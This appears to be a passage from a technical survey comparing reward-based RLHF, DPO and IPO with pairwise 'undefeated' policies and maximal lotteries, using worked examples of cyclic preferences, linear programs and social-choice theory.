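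The machine from the first section shows how a stationary policy can replace one with memory. Suppose an agent starts with a working machine, flips a fair coin to decide whether to run it fast or slowly, and then sticks with that choice for ever. Averaged over the two outcomes, it spends 1/3 of its steps running the machine fast, 5/11 running it slowly and 7/33 repairing it. An agent with no memory gets the same shares if, whenever the machine is working, it runs it fast with probability 11/26. This probability is below one half because running fast causes more breakdowns, so the first agent spends fewer steps running the machine when the coin picks fast than when it picks slow.

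The unichain condition excludes some problems with irreversible choices. For example, an agent might start in room A, where it can stay or move permanently to room B or room C, and the three rooms might have the same cyclical margins as the three responses. A stationary policy with any positive probability of leaving A will eventually leave, so in the long run every stationary policy spends either all of its time in A or none. A policy that never leaves A loses to C. One that leaves ends up in B or C and loses to A or to B, depending on the mix, so no stationary policy is undefeated.

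An agent that knows the time step can do better. On the first step it stays with probability 1/2, moves to B with probability 1/3 or to C with probability 1/6, and afterwards it never moves. Its occupancy measure is the undefeated mixture. Colaço Carr and colleagues mention that a simple way to make an environment unichain is to add a small probability of returning to the start from every state. That is reasonable if someone can reset the agent, but it changes the problem if the purpose is to choose well when a choice is permanent.

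The unichain condition also means long-run averages do not depend on where the agent starts. A stationary policy that is undefeated at the start is therefore undefeated from any state it reaches later. Many other decision problems with pairwise margins lack this property, as the decision trees below show.

### Finding the policy with a linear program

A linear program maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and standard algorithms solve it in time polynomial in its size. The textbook program for a zero-sum game lists every pure strategy of each player. In a contest, these are the deterministic stationary policies. With |S| states and |A| actions there are |A|^|S| of them, so 10 states and 4 actions give 1,048,576 policies.

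Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the list by working with occupancy measures. Let F be a matrix with one row per state and one column per state-action pair. The entry in row s′ and column (s, a) is T(s′ | s, a), minus 1 if s = s′. The balance condition on an occupancy measure x is then Fx = 0.

Fix a policy x. Its strongest rival solves a linear program:

minimise xᵀMx′ subject to x′ ≥ 0, 1ᵀx′ = 1 and Fx′ = 0.

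Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and when a solution exists the two have the same optimal value. The dual here has two kinds of variable, a number κ and a vector h with one entry per state:

maximise κ subject to Mᵀx + Fᵀh ≥ κ1.

Here 1 is a vector of ones, and the inequality must hold for every state-action pair. Multiplying both sides by the occupancy measure x′ of any rival policy removes the term with h, because Fx′ = 0, and leaves xᵀMx′ ≥ κ. The margin against every rival is therefore at least κ.

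The dual turns the inner minimisation into a maximisation, so a single program can choose x, h and κ together:

maximise κ subject to Mᵀx + Fᵀh ≥ κ1, x ≥ 0, 1ᵀx = 1 and Fx = 0.

This program has |S||A| + |S| + 1 variables and 2|S||A| + |S| + 1 constraints. With 10 states and 4 actions, that is 51 variables and 91 constraints. The corresponding program for ordinary rewards, which maximises xᵀr, has 40 variables and 51 constraints.

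The vector h allows a poor margin at one step to count against better margins that must follow. Written out for a rival's state-action pair (s, a), the inequality is

Σ x(z) M(z, (s, a)) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s) ≥ κ,

where the first sum runs over all outcomes z and the second over next states s′. In the machine example with M = r − r′, the slow policy has an average reward of 17/11. It therefore has a margin of −16/11 over a fast step, −5/11 over a slow step and 50/11 over a repair. Set h to 0 while the machine works and to 50/11 while it is broken. The left-hand side becomes 9/11 for a fast step and 0 for the other two, so the slow policy guarantees κ = 0. A rival gains whenever it runs the machine fast, but loses more through the extra repairs.

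The minimax argument shows that the best κ is zero, so solving the program means finding an x and an h that satisfy the constraints at κ = 0. With one state, F is zero and h disappears from the constraints, which reduce to the column check from the running example.

Despite its polynomial bound, the method is impractical for large problems because the program requires the transition probabilities and the full table of margins. For 40 state-action pairs, that table contains 780 comparisons. Colaço Carr and colleagues recommend the method only for small environments. For larger ones, they propose an iterative algorithm that approaches an undefeated policy.

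### Earlier work on games of this kind

Contests belong to the same complexity class as ordinary decision processes. Colaço Carr and colleagues call this surprising because contests are strictly more general, but older results make it much less so. The link between zero-sum games and linear programs is as old as both subjects, and Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024) describe seven decades of work on the equivalence between the minimax theorem and linear-programming duality. In 1953 Abraham Charnes showed that a matrix game with linear constraints on the players' mixed strategies can still be written as a linear program. A contest has this form, with M as the payoff matrix, x and x′ as the mixed strategies, and the balance equations as the constraints.

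A closer precedent is *Zero-sum constrained stochastic games with independent state processes* (Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2005), which studies two players who each control a separate Markov chain. Neither player's actions affect the other's transitions, but both players affect a cost that one wants to minimise and the other to maximise. The paper derives linear programs for the value of the game and the optimal policies, and applies them to a wireless network in which each player has limited power. A contest is very similar, but its two chains are copies of the same chain, its payoff obeys the sign rule, and it has no additional constraints such as power limits.

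The separate chains also matter for the result on memory. In *Constrained cost-coupled stochastic games with independent state processes*, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues (2008) consider several players with time-average costs, each of whom sees only their own state and actions. They note that in stochastic games in general, equilibrium strategies may have to depend on the whole history, even when the game is zero-sum. Two players in a shared environment can respond to what the other has done, but in a contest the rival acts in a separate copy of the environment, so the agent has nothing to respond to.

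The sign rule is also easier to satisfy with separate copies of the environment. In *Playing Markov Games Without Observing Payoffs*, Ablin and Cohen (2025) study games with a shared state in which swapping the players' strategies reverses the expected payoff. They prove that if this holds for all history-dependent strategies, nothing the players do after their actions first differ can change the expected remaining payoff. A contest has no such restriction, because swapping the policies reverses the margin in any environment.

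Gilbert and Spanjaard had already proved a related result for pairwise preferences. A polynomial-size linear program finds the best randomised plan in a decision tree, where each possible course of events has its own node. If the plan must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Under the transitive "weighted linear" utility, however, both versions can be solved in polynomial time. Colaço Carr and colleagues do not cite this work when they write that complexity results for reinforcement learning with pairwise preferences were missing. Their own theorem covers environments that can run for ever and return to the same states, which a finite tree does not. Their proof that memory brings no advantage is at least as useful as the complexity bound.

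### Optimal now and optimal later

Decision trees also show how a plan can be optimal at the start but not later. Gilbert and Spanjaard use a version of the Allais paradox by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Most people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000. Suppose someone with these preferences has a 75 per cent chance of getting nothing, and otherwise chooses between the certain $3,000 and the 80 per cent chance of $4,000. Before the first stage, the best plan is to gamble, because it gives a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 overall, compared with a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 for the safe plan. If they reach the second stage, the best choice is the certain $3,000.

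An agent that worked backwards from the end, as it can with ordinary expected utility, would therefore miss the best plan. Gilbert and Spanjaard distinguish a "sophisticated" decision maker, which predicts its later choices and works backwards, from a "resolute" one, which picks the best plan at the start and keeps to it. Working backwards leaves the sophisticated one open to the money pump. Their optimum is defined for the resolute kind, as is the optimum in every result in this section that compares complete policies.

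Contests avoid the conflict because an early event does not affect a long-run average in a unichain environment. In a problem that ends after a few steps, a resolute agent may have to take an action that it would reject if it started from that point. The designer therefore has to decide whether the preferences apply to the whole plan or to each situation separately.

### Margins over trajectories and final states

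The theorems for contests assume that the judge compares one state-action pair with another, and that the objective averages these comparisons over time. That average leaves out how steps combine within a run. For example, the coin-flipping agent above runs the machine either always fast or always slowly in each run, while the agent without memory uses both speeds within a run. The two agents perform equally in a contest, but a judge who compares whole runs may strongly prefer one.

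Under trajectory-level margins, an undefeated policy may need memory. Suppose an agent acts twice in a single state, choosing left or right each time, and the judge compares the four possible trajectories. Left-left, right-right and left-right have the same cyclical margins as A, B and C, and right-left loses to all three. The only undefeated distribution gives left-left probability 1/2, right-right 1/3 and left-right 1/6. To produce it, the agent goes left first with probability 2/3. After going left, it goes left again with probability 3/4, and after going right, it always goes right again.

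A Markov policy's action can depend on the current step but not on earlier actions, so its second action is independent of its first. If it sometimes produces left-left and sometimes right-right, it must sometimes produce right-left as well. No Markov policy is undefeated in this problem.

This affects Swamy and colleagues' approach, which compares trajectories but defines policies as functions of the current state. Their existence proof uses Sion's generalisation of the minimax theorem and applies to probability distributions over policies. In the two-step example, an agent could draw one of three deterministic policies before each run and follow it to the end. Swamy and colleagues then replace the distribution with a single policy that produces each trajectory with the same probability as the distribution does. In general, that policy needs memory, even if every policy in the distribution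 is Markov. Colaço Carr and colleagues similarly criticise the practical version of the algorithm for approximating history-dependent policies with Markov ones without justification.

According to Colaço Carr and colleagues, the earlier papers *Human-in-the-loop* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) and *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also compare whole trajectories. Both optimise over history-dependent policies and give no guarantee for Markov ones. A designer can always restore the guarantee by making the history part of the state, but the number of states then grows exponentially with the length of the run. With one original state, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 1,048,576 possible trajectories, as many as there were deterministic policies in the earlier example, so the linear program would again be far too large.

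Comparing only final states is a less demanding alternative. *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, 2015) applied Fishburn's preference model to decision processes with a fixed number of steps. It treated the search for an optimal policy as a game and used a "double oracle" method, which solves the game for a small set of policies, adds each player's best reply to the other's current strategy, and repeats until no reply brings an improvement. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities* (Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2016) then introduced an algorithm that learns from experience, based on fictitious play, in which each player responds to the other's average past behaviour.

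Colaço Carr and colleagues observe that these two papers consider only Markov policies and do not compare them with history-dependent ones. When the margin depends only on final states, a standard construction shows that Markov policies can do just as well. For any history-dependent policy, there is a Markov policy that chooses each action with the average probability that the original gives it in that state at that time step. The two policies reach each state with the same probability at every step, including the last, so they have the same expected margin against every rival. The policy must take into account how many steps remain, because the best action may change as the end approaches, but not how the agent reached its current state.

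## What RLHF optimises when it fits a reward to comparisons

RLHF and the search for an undefeated policy can start from the same pairwise comparisons. But in standard RLHF, the comparisons affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

In group-based training, the developer samples several responses to each prompt, scores each one and subtracts the group's average score. Many implementations also divide by the group's standard deviation. Before that division, the result is the response's average margin over the group, where the margin of y over y′ is r(y) − r(y′). These margins are additive, so the policy still maximises a scalar reward, and the training is less comparative than it may look.

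### Fitting a reward to the running example

In the running example, judges prefer A to B with probability 0.6, B to C with probability 0.8, and C to A with probability 0.7. No set of scores reproduces all three preferences, so a Bradley-Terry reward model has to compromise. Suppose the data contain each pair equally often. Setting the derivative of the training loss with respect to r(z) to zero gives

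Σ P(z, z′) = Σ σ(r(z) − r(z′)), summing over the other responses z′.

The left-hand side is the total of z's win probabilities against the other two responses, and the right-hand side is the total that the model predicts. The fit therefore gets each response's total right, but not necessarily its result against each opponent. The true totals are 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 for A, 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 for B and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 for C. Scores of 0 for A and C and log 1.5, or about 0.405, for B reproduce these totals:

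| Comparison | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C over A | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The fit subtracts 0.2, the average of the three margins, from each margin around the cycle. Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximises this reward always plays B, which loses to A 40 to 60.

### How the sampled pairs change the reward

Now suppose the data contain only the pairs A–B and C–A. Two score differences can match two preferences exactly, so the fit is perfect on its training data. It puts C first, A second and B last, and predicts that judges prefer C to B with probability 7/9, or about 0.78. The true probability is 0.2, so the policy that always plays C loses to B by 20 to 80. Depending on which pairs the developer collects, any of the three responses can come out on top:

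| Pairs in the data | Order of the fitted scores | Result for the top response |
|---|---|---|
| All three | B, then A and C tied | loses to A, 40–60 |
| A–B and C–A | C, A, B | loses to B, 20–80 |
| A–B and B–C | A, B, C | loses to C, 30–70 |
| B–C and C–A | B, C, A | loses to A, 40–60 |

Munos and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose both responses in every pair come independently from a distribution μ, such as the model the developer wants to improve. With unlimited data, the fitted Bradley-Terry model then gives each response the correct average win rate against μ. Since a response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, the reward ranks responses by this average, which is their Borda score with μ as the comparison set. Unless the Bradley-Terry model reproduces every preference exactly, some other distribution over the same responses would give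 different reward differences.

In the ideal case, a model that takes both responses as input does not have this problem, because its best prediction for a pair is the share of judges who prefer one response to the other, however often that pair appears in the data. Munos and colleagues add that with limited data or an imperfect network, the predictions will be less accurate for pairs that are rare in the data.

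The difference matters most when a developer repeats the process, collecting new comparisons from each new policy. If 80 per cent of the sampled responses are B and the rest are split equally between A and C, the fitted reward ranks A first. If 80 per cent are A, it ranks C first, and if 80 per cent are C, it ranks B first. Repeated rounds of fitting and training could therefore cycle through the three responses indefinitely. A reward fitted to data from the undefeated mix of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 would score all three equally. Munos and colleagues argue that RLHF needs a new reward model at each round, whereas developers can keep a pairwise model and extend it with the new comparisons.

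Real datasets are also much sparser than this example. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with a public chatbot arena that had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with about N/2 comparisons. The number of random comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores grows at least as fast as N log N. A reward model can work with fewer only because it learns from features that responses to different prompts share. With one comparison per prompt, the data cannot reveal a cycle in preferences among responses to the same prompt, so a developer could miss one even if the reward model fits the data well.

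Sun and colleagues also propose dropping the Bradley-Terry model and training an ordinary classifier to predict, from a single response, whether it won its comparison. The classifier's best prediction is the response's average win rate against the opponents in the data. With equal sampling, this win rate is 0.45 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.45 for C, so B still ranks highest.

### Borda winners and Copeland winners

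Swamy and colleagues liken reward models and DPO to computing a "Copeland winner", which they define as the option with the largest row sum in the preference matrix. The term usually means the option with the best record of majority wins and losses. The two definitions agree in their example because every entry in the matrix is 1, 0 or −1. When the entries are probabilities, the row sum also depends on the size of each win, and the option with the largest sum is the Borda winner. In the running example, each response beats one rival and loses to the other, so all three tie on Copeland's count, but B is the only Borda winner.

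The two can also differ without a cycle. If the first two preferences stay the same but judges prefer A to C with probability 0.55, A beats both B and C, so it is the Copeland winner and "always A" is undefeated. But a reward model fitted to equally sampled pairs ranks B first, because B has the highest win total (1.2, against 1.15 for A and 0.65 for C). B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A.

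Swamy and colleagues' main criticism applies to Borda winners too. When two responses have almost the same Borda total, noise in the data determines which gets the higher score, and a policy that maximises the reward without a penalty will produce only that one.

### When Bradley-Terry holds but the objectives disagree

So far the reward model has been wrong about some of the preferences. As in the machine example, the two objectives can disagree even when it is right about all of them. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds exactly. One policy always yields an outcome with reward 1, while another yields 10 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 2 against 1. But if a judge compares one outcome from each policy, the probability of preferring the sure thing is

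0.8 σ(1 − 0) + 0.2 σ(1 − 10) ≈ 0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.585.

If the prize were 100 instead of 10, the gamble's expected reward would rise to 20, but the judge would still prefer the sure thing 58.5 per cent of the time, because a win counts as one win however large the prize.

The disagreement disappears if the agent can choose any single outcome freely, because it could then take the outcome with reward 10 every time. Under Bradley-Terry, the outcome with the highest reward beats or ties with every other outcome, so a policy that always produces it maximises expected reward and is also undefeated. The two objectives can favour different policies only if something prevents this choice, as the risk of a breakdown did in the machine example from the first section.

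A language model can in principle produce any response, but training may restrict how it distributes probability. In an example by Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must give the first response exactly twice the probability of the second. Expected reward is highest, at about 0.73, when the policy gives the first response probability 2/3 and the second 1/3. Always giving the third response has an expected reward of only about 0.69, but judges prefer it to the mixture with probability 50/99, or about 0.505. Munos and colleagues point out that a KL penalty can act like this constraint. If the reference model makes the first response twice as likely as the second, a large penalty nearly enforces that ratio.

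Whether the reward's scale matters also depends on what the agent can choose. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. This holds for a system that generates several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, but not for a policy that has to average over outcomes. Suppose a policy must choose between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble with a 20% chance of 10 and otherwise 0. The gamble has the higher expected reward, at 2. Taking the square root of each reward leaves the order of 0, 1 and 10 unchanged but lowers the gamble's expected reward to 0.63, so the certain reward becomes the better choice. Under a KL penalty, even doubling every reward changes the best policy, because it has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β.

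### The link between probabilities and margins

A developer who wants the pairwise method to agree with expected reward can use log-odds as margins, as Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest. The expected margin of the sure thing over the gamble is then

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1,

so the gamble wins by exactly the difference in expected reward. With M = P − 1/2, the sure thing wins by 0.085. The judge's preferences are the same in both cases, but the undefeated policy is different. Using log-odds does not assume the Bradley-Terry model, because M can still assign a separate number to each pair.

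The link matters much less in the running example. With log-odds as margins, the undefeated policy gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.15, compared with 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 when M = P − 1/2. A margin that records only which response most judges prefer would give each a probability of 1/3.

Log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. Raising a win probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.405 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 0.99 to 0.9933. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, question whether a developer would want to reward those two changes equally. To study the choice, they define a family of objectives, called Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO), with a function Ψ that converts probabilities into values. Ψ can be any function that never decreases. The policy π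 is chosen to maximise

E[Ψ(P(y, y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y comes from π, y′ comes from a fixed comparator μ, and π₀ is the reference model. In their setting, μ is the policy that generated the comparison data.

Because μ is fixed, the average over y′ does not depend on π. Write g(y) for the average of Ψ(P(y, y′)) over y′. The objective becomes E[g(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀), which is the RLHF objective with g as the reward. To find the best policy, define

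π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(g(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting this into the objective gives

E[g(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The last KL term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the best policy for any choice of Ψ.

### RLHF and DPO as the logit case

The logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), converts probabilities into log-odds. With this choice of Ψ, Ψ(P(y, y′)) = r(y) − r(y′) under Bradley-Terry, so g(y) equals r(y) minus a constant. The constant cancels when Z normalises the probabilities, so the best policy is the one standard RLHF would find with the true reward.

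DPO uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

DPO inserts this expression into the reward model's training loss. The loss depends only on differences between rewards, so Z cancels and leaves

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − β log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))),

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. In the running example, the policy's implicit scores differ by the same amounts as the fitted rewards. With all pairs equally common, a reference model that gives each response the same probability and β = 0.1, both RLHF and DPO give B a probability of about 97 per cent.

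Azar and colleagues show that the logit can make the KL penalty ineffective. Suppose judges always prefer y to y′. Bradley-Terry can match this only with an infinite difference in reward, so the best policy gives y′ zero probability, however large the penalty's weight β is. Small samples can have the same effect. If judges prefer y with probability 0.8 and the data contain three comparisons, y wins all three about 51 per cent of the time, and the estimated preference is then 1. Azar and colleagues suggest that this affects RLHF with a separate reward model less, because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the infinite values that would fit the data perfectly. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

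### IPO as the identity case

Azar and colleagues address this by using the probability itself, Ψ(q) = q, and call the resulting method identity preference optimisation (IPO). The reward g(y) is now the probability that a judge prefers y to a response from μ, so two responses can differ in reward by at most 1. The KL penalty therefore keeps its effect even when every judge agrees.

IPO also trains on pairs without a reward model. For two responses, let h be the log of the factor by which the policy has changed their probability ratio relative to the reference model:

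h(y, y′) = log(π(y) / π(y′)) − log(π₀(y) / π₀(y′)).

The formula for π* implies that h(y, y′) should equal (g(y) − g(y′))/β. The comparison data do not contain g, but Azar and colleagues prove that the policy can learn from individual judgements instead. For a pair in which the judge preferred y⁺, the loss is, up to a constant,

(h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2β))².

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, so when all judges prefer the same response, training widens the gap without limit. The IPO loss is lowest at a finite gap and rises beyond it. When judges disagree about a pair, their opposing judgements pull the gap back towards zero.

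IPO does not assume Bradley-Terry, but it still gives each response a single number, its average win rate against μ. A Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by the same quantity when both responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. In the running example with equal sampling, this win rate, g, is 0.467 for A, 0.567 for B and 0.467 for C. With the same uniform reference model and β = 0.1, IPO gives B a probability of about 58 per cent instead of 97. As β shrinks, B's probability approaches 100 per cent under IPO too, and the policy's win rate against A approaches 40 per cent.

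### Win rate against a fixed comparator

Every ΨPO objective is a scalar objective because its comparator is fixed. The same holds for any preference margin against a fixed rival x′, where the reward is Mx′. Some recent papers treat win rate itself as the objective, but whether this goes beyond scalar rewards depends on the comparator.

*Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data. It defines a family of objectives in which a function h transforms the preference probabilities and an "anchor" distribution supplies the responses to compare against. In RLHF, h is the logit, and the objective includes a KL penalty and a reward model that assumes Bradley-Terry. The paper also proves that, under Bradley-Terry, maximising any of these win rates without a penalty maximises all the others, whatever the anchor. This agrees with the earlier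 argument that, when the agent can choose freely, the response with the highest reward is best under every objective. The result does not cover the gamble because the agent cannot choose its best outcome every time.

When Bradley-Terry fails, the choice of anchor can determine which policy is best. In the running example, the best response is C if the anchor always plays A, A if it always plays B, and B if it always plays C. Against a uniform anchor, the best policy is "always B", which has a win rate of 57 per cent, counting ties as half a win. The undefeated policy ties with everything, so its win rate is 50 per cent. A leaderboard that used the uniform policy as its only opponent would therefore rank the undefeated policy below "always B", even though "always B" loses to A.

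A fixed comparator is still useful for evaluation. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies systems that generate N responses and keep the highest-scoring one. One quantity it estimates is the probability that a judge prefers this response to one from a reference policy, such as the policy that produced the second response in each logged pair. Estimating this win rate does not require assuming the Bradley-Terry model, but the data must identify the preference probabilities for the responses involved. The win rate measures improvement over the chosen reference and does not establish how the system would do against other policies.

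Munos and colleagues trained one summarisation model against a fixed opponent, the fine-tuned model from which all their models started. A large language model acting as judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the opponent's 94.3 per cent of the time. Another model, trained against its own current policy, reached 98.3 per cent against the same opponent and beat the first model 78.9 per cent of the time. These results are weak evidence against using a fixed opponent as the objective. A model that had fully optimised its win rate against the starting model should have had the highest win rate against it, but the first model had the lowest of all the trained models. Munos and colleagues also did not tune the settings separately for each method, so poor optimisation may explain the result.

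A method goes beyond scalar rewards when the comparator changes with the policy, or when an adversary chooses it to exploit the policy's weaknesses. Swamy and colleagues reward a trajectory by the proportion of other trajectories from the current policy that it beats, while Colaço Carr and colleagues reward a state-action pair by its expected margin over the current policy's long-run behaviour. At any one step, both methods maximise an ordinary reward, but they recompute it as the policy changes. If margins are additive, recomputing the reward doesn't change the goal, because a new comparator shifts every outcome's reward by the same amount, but with margins like those between A, B and C, it can change which outcome has the highest reward.

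## Preferences pooled across people and criteria

A preference probability such as 0.6 usually pools many judgements, made by different people or by different standards. Pooling can create a cycle that no individual judge has, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with three people who rank three colours:

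- Ana ranks red first, then blue, then green.
- Bob ranks green first, then red, then blue.
- Carla ranks blue first, then green, then red.

Two of the three people prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

Consistent rankings can only produce a cycle if its three probabilities add up to 2 or less, because each ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences. In the colour example each probability is 2/3, so the total is exactly 2. In the running example they are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, which add up to 2.1, so at least a tenth of the judges must have cyclical preferences of their own. If judges preferred C to A with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7, three groups with consistent rankings could produce the cycle: 40 per cent who rank the responses A, B, C, 40 per cent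 who rank them B, C, A, and 20 per cent who rank them C, A, B.

A single person's preferences can form a cycle for the same reason, with criteria in place of voters. In 1954 Kenneth May described people who compare options on three criteria and prefer whichever is better on two of them. Suppose the order is A, B, C for accuracy, B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity. Then A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

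*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes combining several objectives into one measure as a common cause of cycles. This is true of May's rule, which counts the criteria favouring each option and ignores how much better the option is on each. But no cycle can arise if the judge scores each response on each criterion and adds the scores with fixed weights, because every response then has a single total.

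### Maximal lotteries

Voting theorists had already studied the undefeated policy, which they call a maximal lottery, as a way to handle such cycles. Germain Kreweras proposed a version in 1965 that depends only on which option wins each majority vote, and Fishburn developed the idea in 1984 using margins that can also reflect the size of the majority. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, the method of Munos and colleagues, has the same solution if indifferent people choose at random.

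Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that two requirements single out maximal lotteries:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too.
- Composition-consistency: suppose some options are variants of each other, so that every voter ranks them next to one another. Adding variants leaves the probabilities of the other options unchanged, and the variants share their joint probability as they would if they were the only options.

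Maximal lotteries satisfy the first requirement, population-consistency, because merging two groups averages their margins, so a lottery with no negative margin in either group has none in the merged group. This argument works for M = P − 1/2 but not for log-odds, because the log-odds of a merged group are not the average of the two groups' log-odds. Brandl and colleagues note that cubing every margin also breaks population-consistency.

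To illustrate the second requirement, suppose a language model can phrase B in two ways, and judges prefer the first. The undefeated policy still gives A probability 1/2 and C probability 1/6, and the preferred phrasing of B gets all of the remaining 1/3. A reward model is less stable. In the running example, it ranks B first when all pairs are sampled equally often. But if A has three equally good phrasings, the win totals against the other four responses become 1.9 for each version of A, 2.0 for B and 2.3 for C, so C ranks first.

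No rule that only selects winning options, without assigning them probabilities, can meet both requirements. Borda's rule, for example, is population-consistent but fails the test with variants. The uniqueness theorem also assumes that the rule is continuous, respects unanimous preferences and rarely leaves several lotteries to choose from. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the result from shares of voters to finite numbers of voters. The extended result still requires an unlimited supply of possible options. When the supply is finite, as when a model's responses have a maximum length, other rules can satisfy both requirements, although Brandl and Brandt state that every lottery those rules return is approximately maximal.

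Maximal lotteries also give probability 1 to the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other, if one exists. More generally, they give probability only to options in the Smith set, the smallest set whose members each beat every option outside it. Suppose an undefeated policy gave some probability to options outside this set. If it also gave some to options inside, a policy that kept only the inside part, in the same proportions, would tie with that part and beat the rest, so it would defeat the original. If it gave none to options inside, any member of the set would defeat it.

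### A small change in the population

Munos and colleagues argue that an undefeated policy also reflects a divided population better than a reward does. Their example has three responses and three types of people. Type 1 firmly prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 firmly prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 firmly prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is equally likely to choose either response in the other two pairs.

If type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other two types 1/3 + ε/2 each, the pooled margins are 1/6 − ε/2 for y₂ over y₁, and 1/6 + ε/4 for both y₁ over y₃ and y₃ over y₂. The total win probabilities are 1 + 3ε/4 for y₁, 1 − 3ε/4 for y₂ and 1 for y₃. A reward model fitted to equally sampled pairs therefore ranks y₁ first when ε is positive and y₂ first when it is negative. The formula for three options in a cycle gives an undefeated policy with probabilities of 1/3 + ε/2 for y₁ and y₂, and 1/3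 − ε for y₃.

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of type 1 | 32.3% | 34.3% |
| Share of types 2 and 3, each | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Policy with the highest reward | always y₁ | always y₂ |
| Undefeated policy (y₁, y₂, y₃) | 33.8%, 33.8%, 32.3% | 32.8%, 32.8%, 34.3% |

Changing one group's share by two percentage points switches the reward-maximising policy from one response to another but barely changes the undefeated policy.

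The contrast depends on the example's preference cycle and on its omission of the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes. The fitted rewards are only about 0.01 apart, so with a uniform reference model and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the probability of y₁ would fall from about 37 to 30 per cent instead of from 100 to 0. With only two responses, which cannot form a cycle, the undefeated policy switches from never giving the first to always giving it when the share of people who prefer it rises from 49.9 to 50.1 per cent.

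### Annotators as voters

The previous section showed that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. They explain that the Borda scores average over all the hidden contexts. A developer who fits one reward to many annotators therefore settles their disagreements by Borda's rule, usually without having chosen it.

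This can overrule a majority. In another example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red first, then green, then blue, and three people rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. But the reward model ranks red first, because red wins seven pairwise votes, against six for blue and two for green. Removing green would put blue first, even though everyone prefers red to green. An undefeated policy gives blue in both cases. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists such failures as a known weakness of Borda's rule, but cites Dai and Fleisig's point that elections have a fixed list of candidates. A language model has a vast space of related responses, and the data change as the model does.

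Borda's rule also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the colour example, the three who favour blue could rank red last. Blue would then win with six pairwise votes, against five for green and four for red. According to Brandl and colleagues, nobody can manipulate a maximal lottery when there is a Condorcet winner.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the Borda order matches the order of average utilities if the variation around each response's average utility is independent and has the same distribution for every response. Some unusual distributions are exceptions. The orders may differ if one group cares a great deal about one response. In their example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college, and most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training the chatbot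 on a reward fitted to users' comparisons leads it to leave the grant out. This spares most users a minor inconvenience, but poorer students may lose their place at college as a result.

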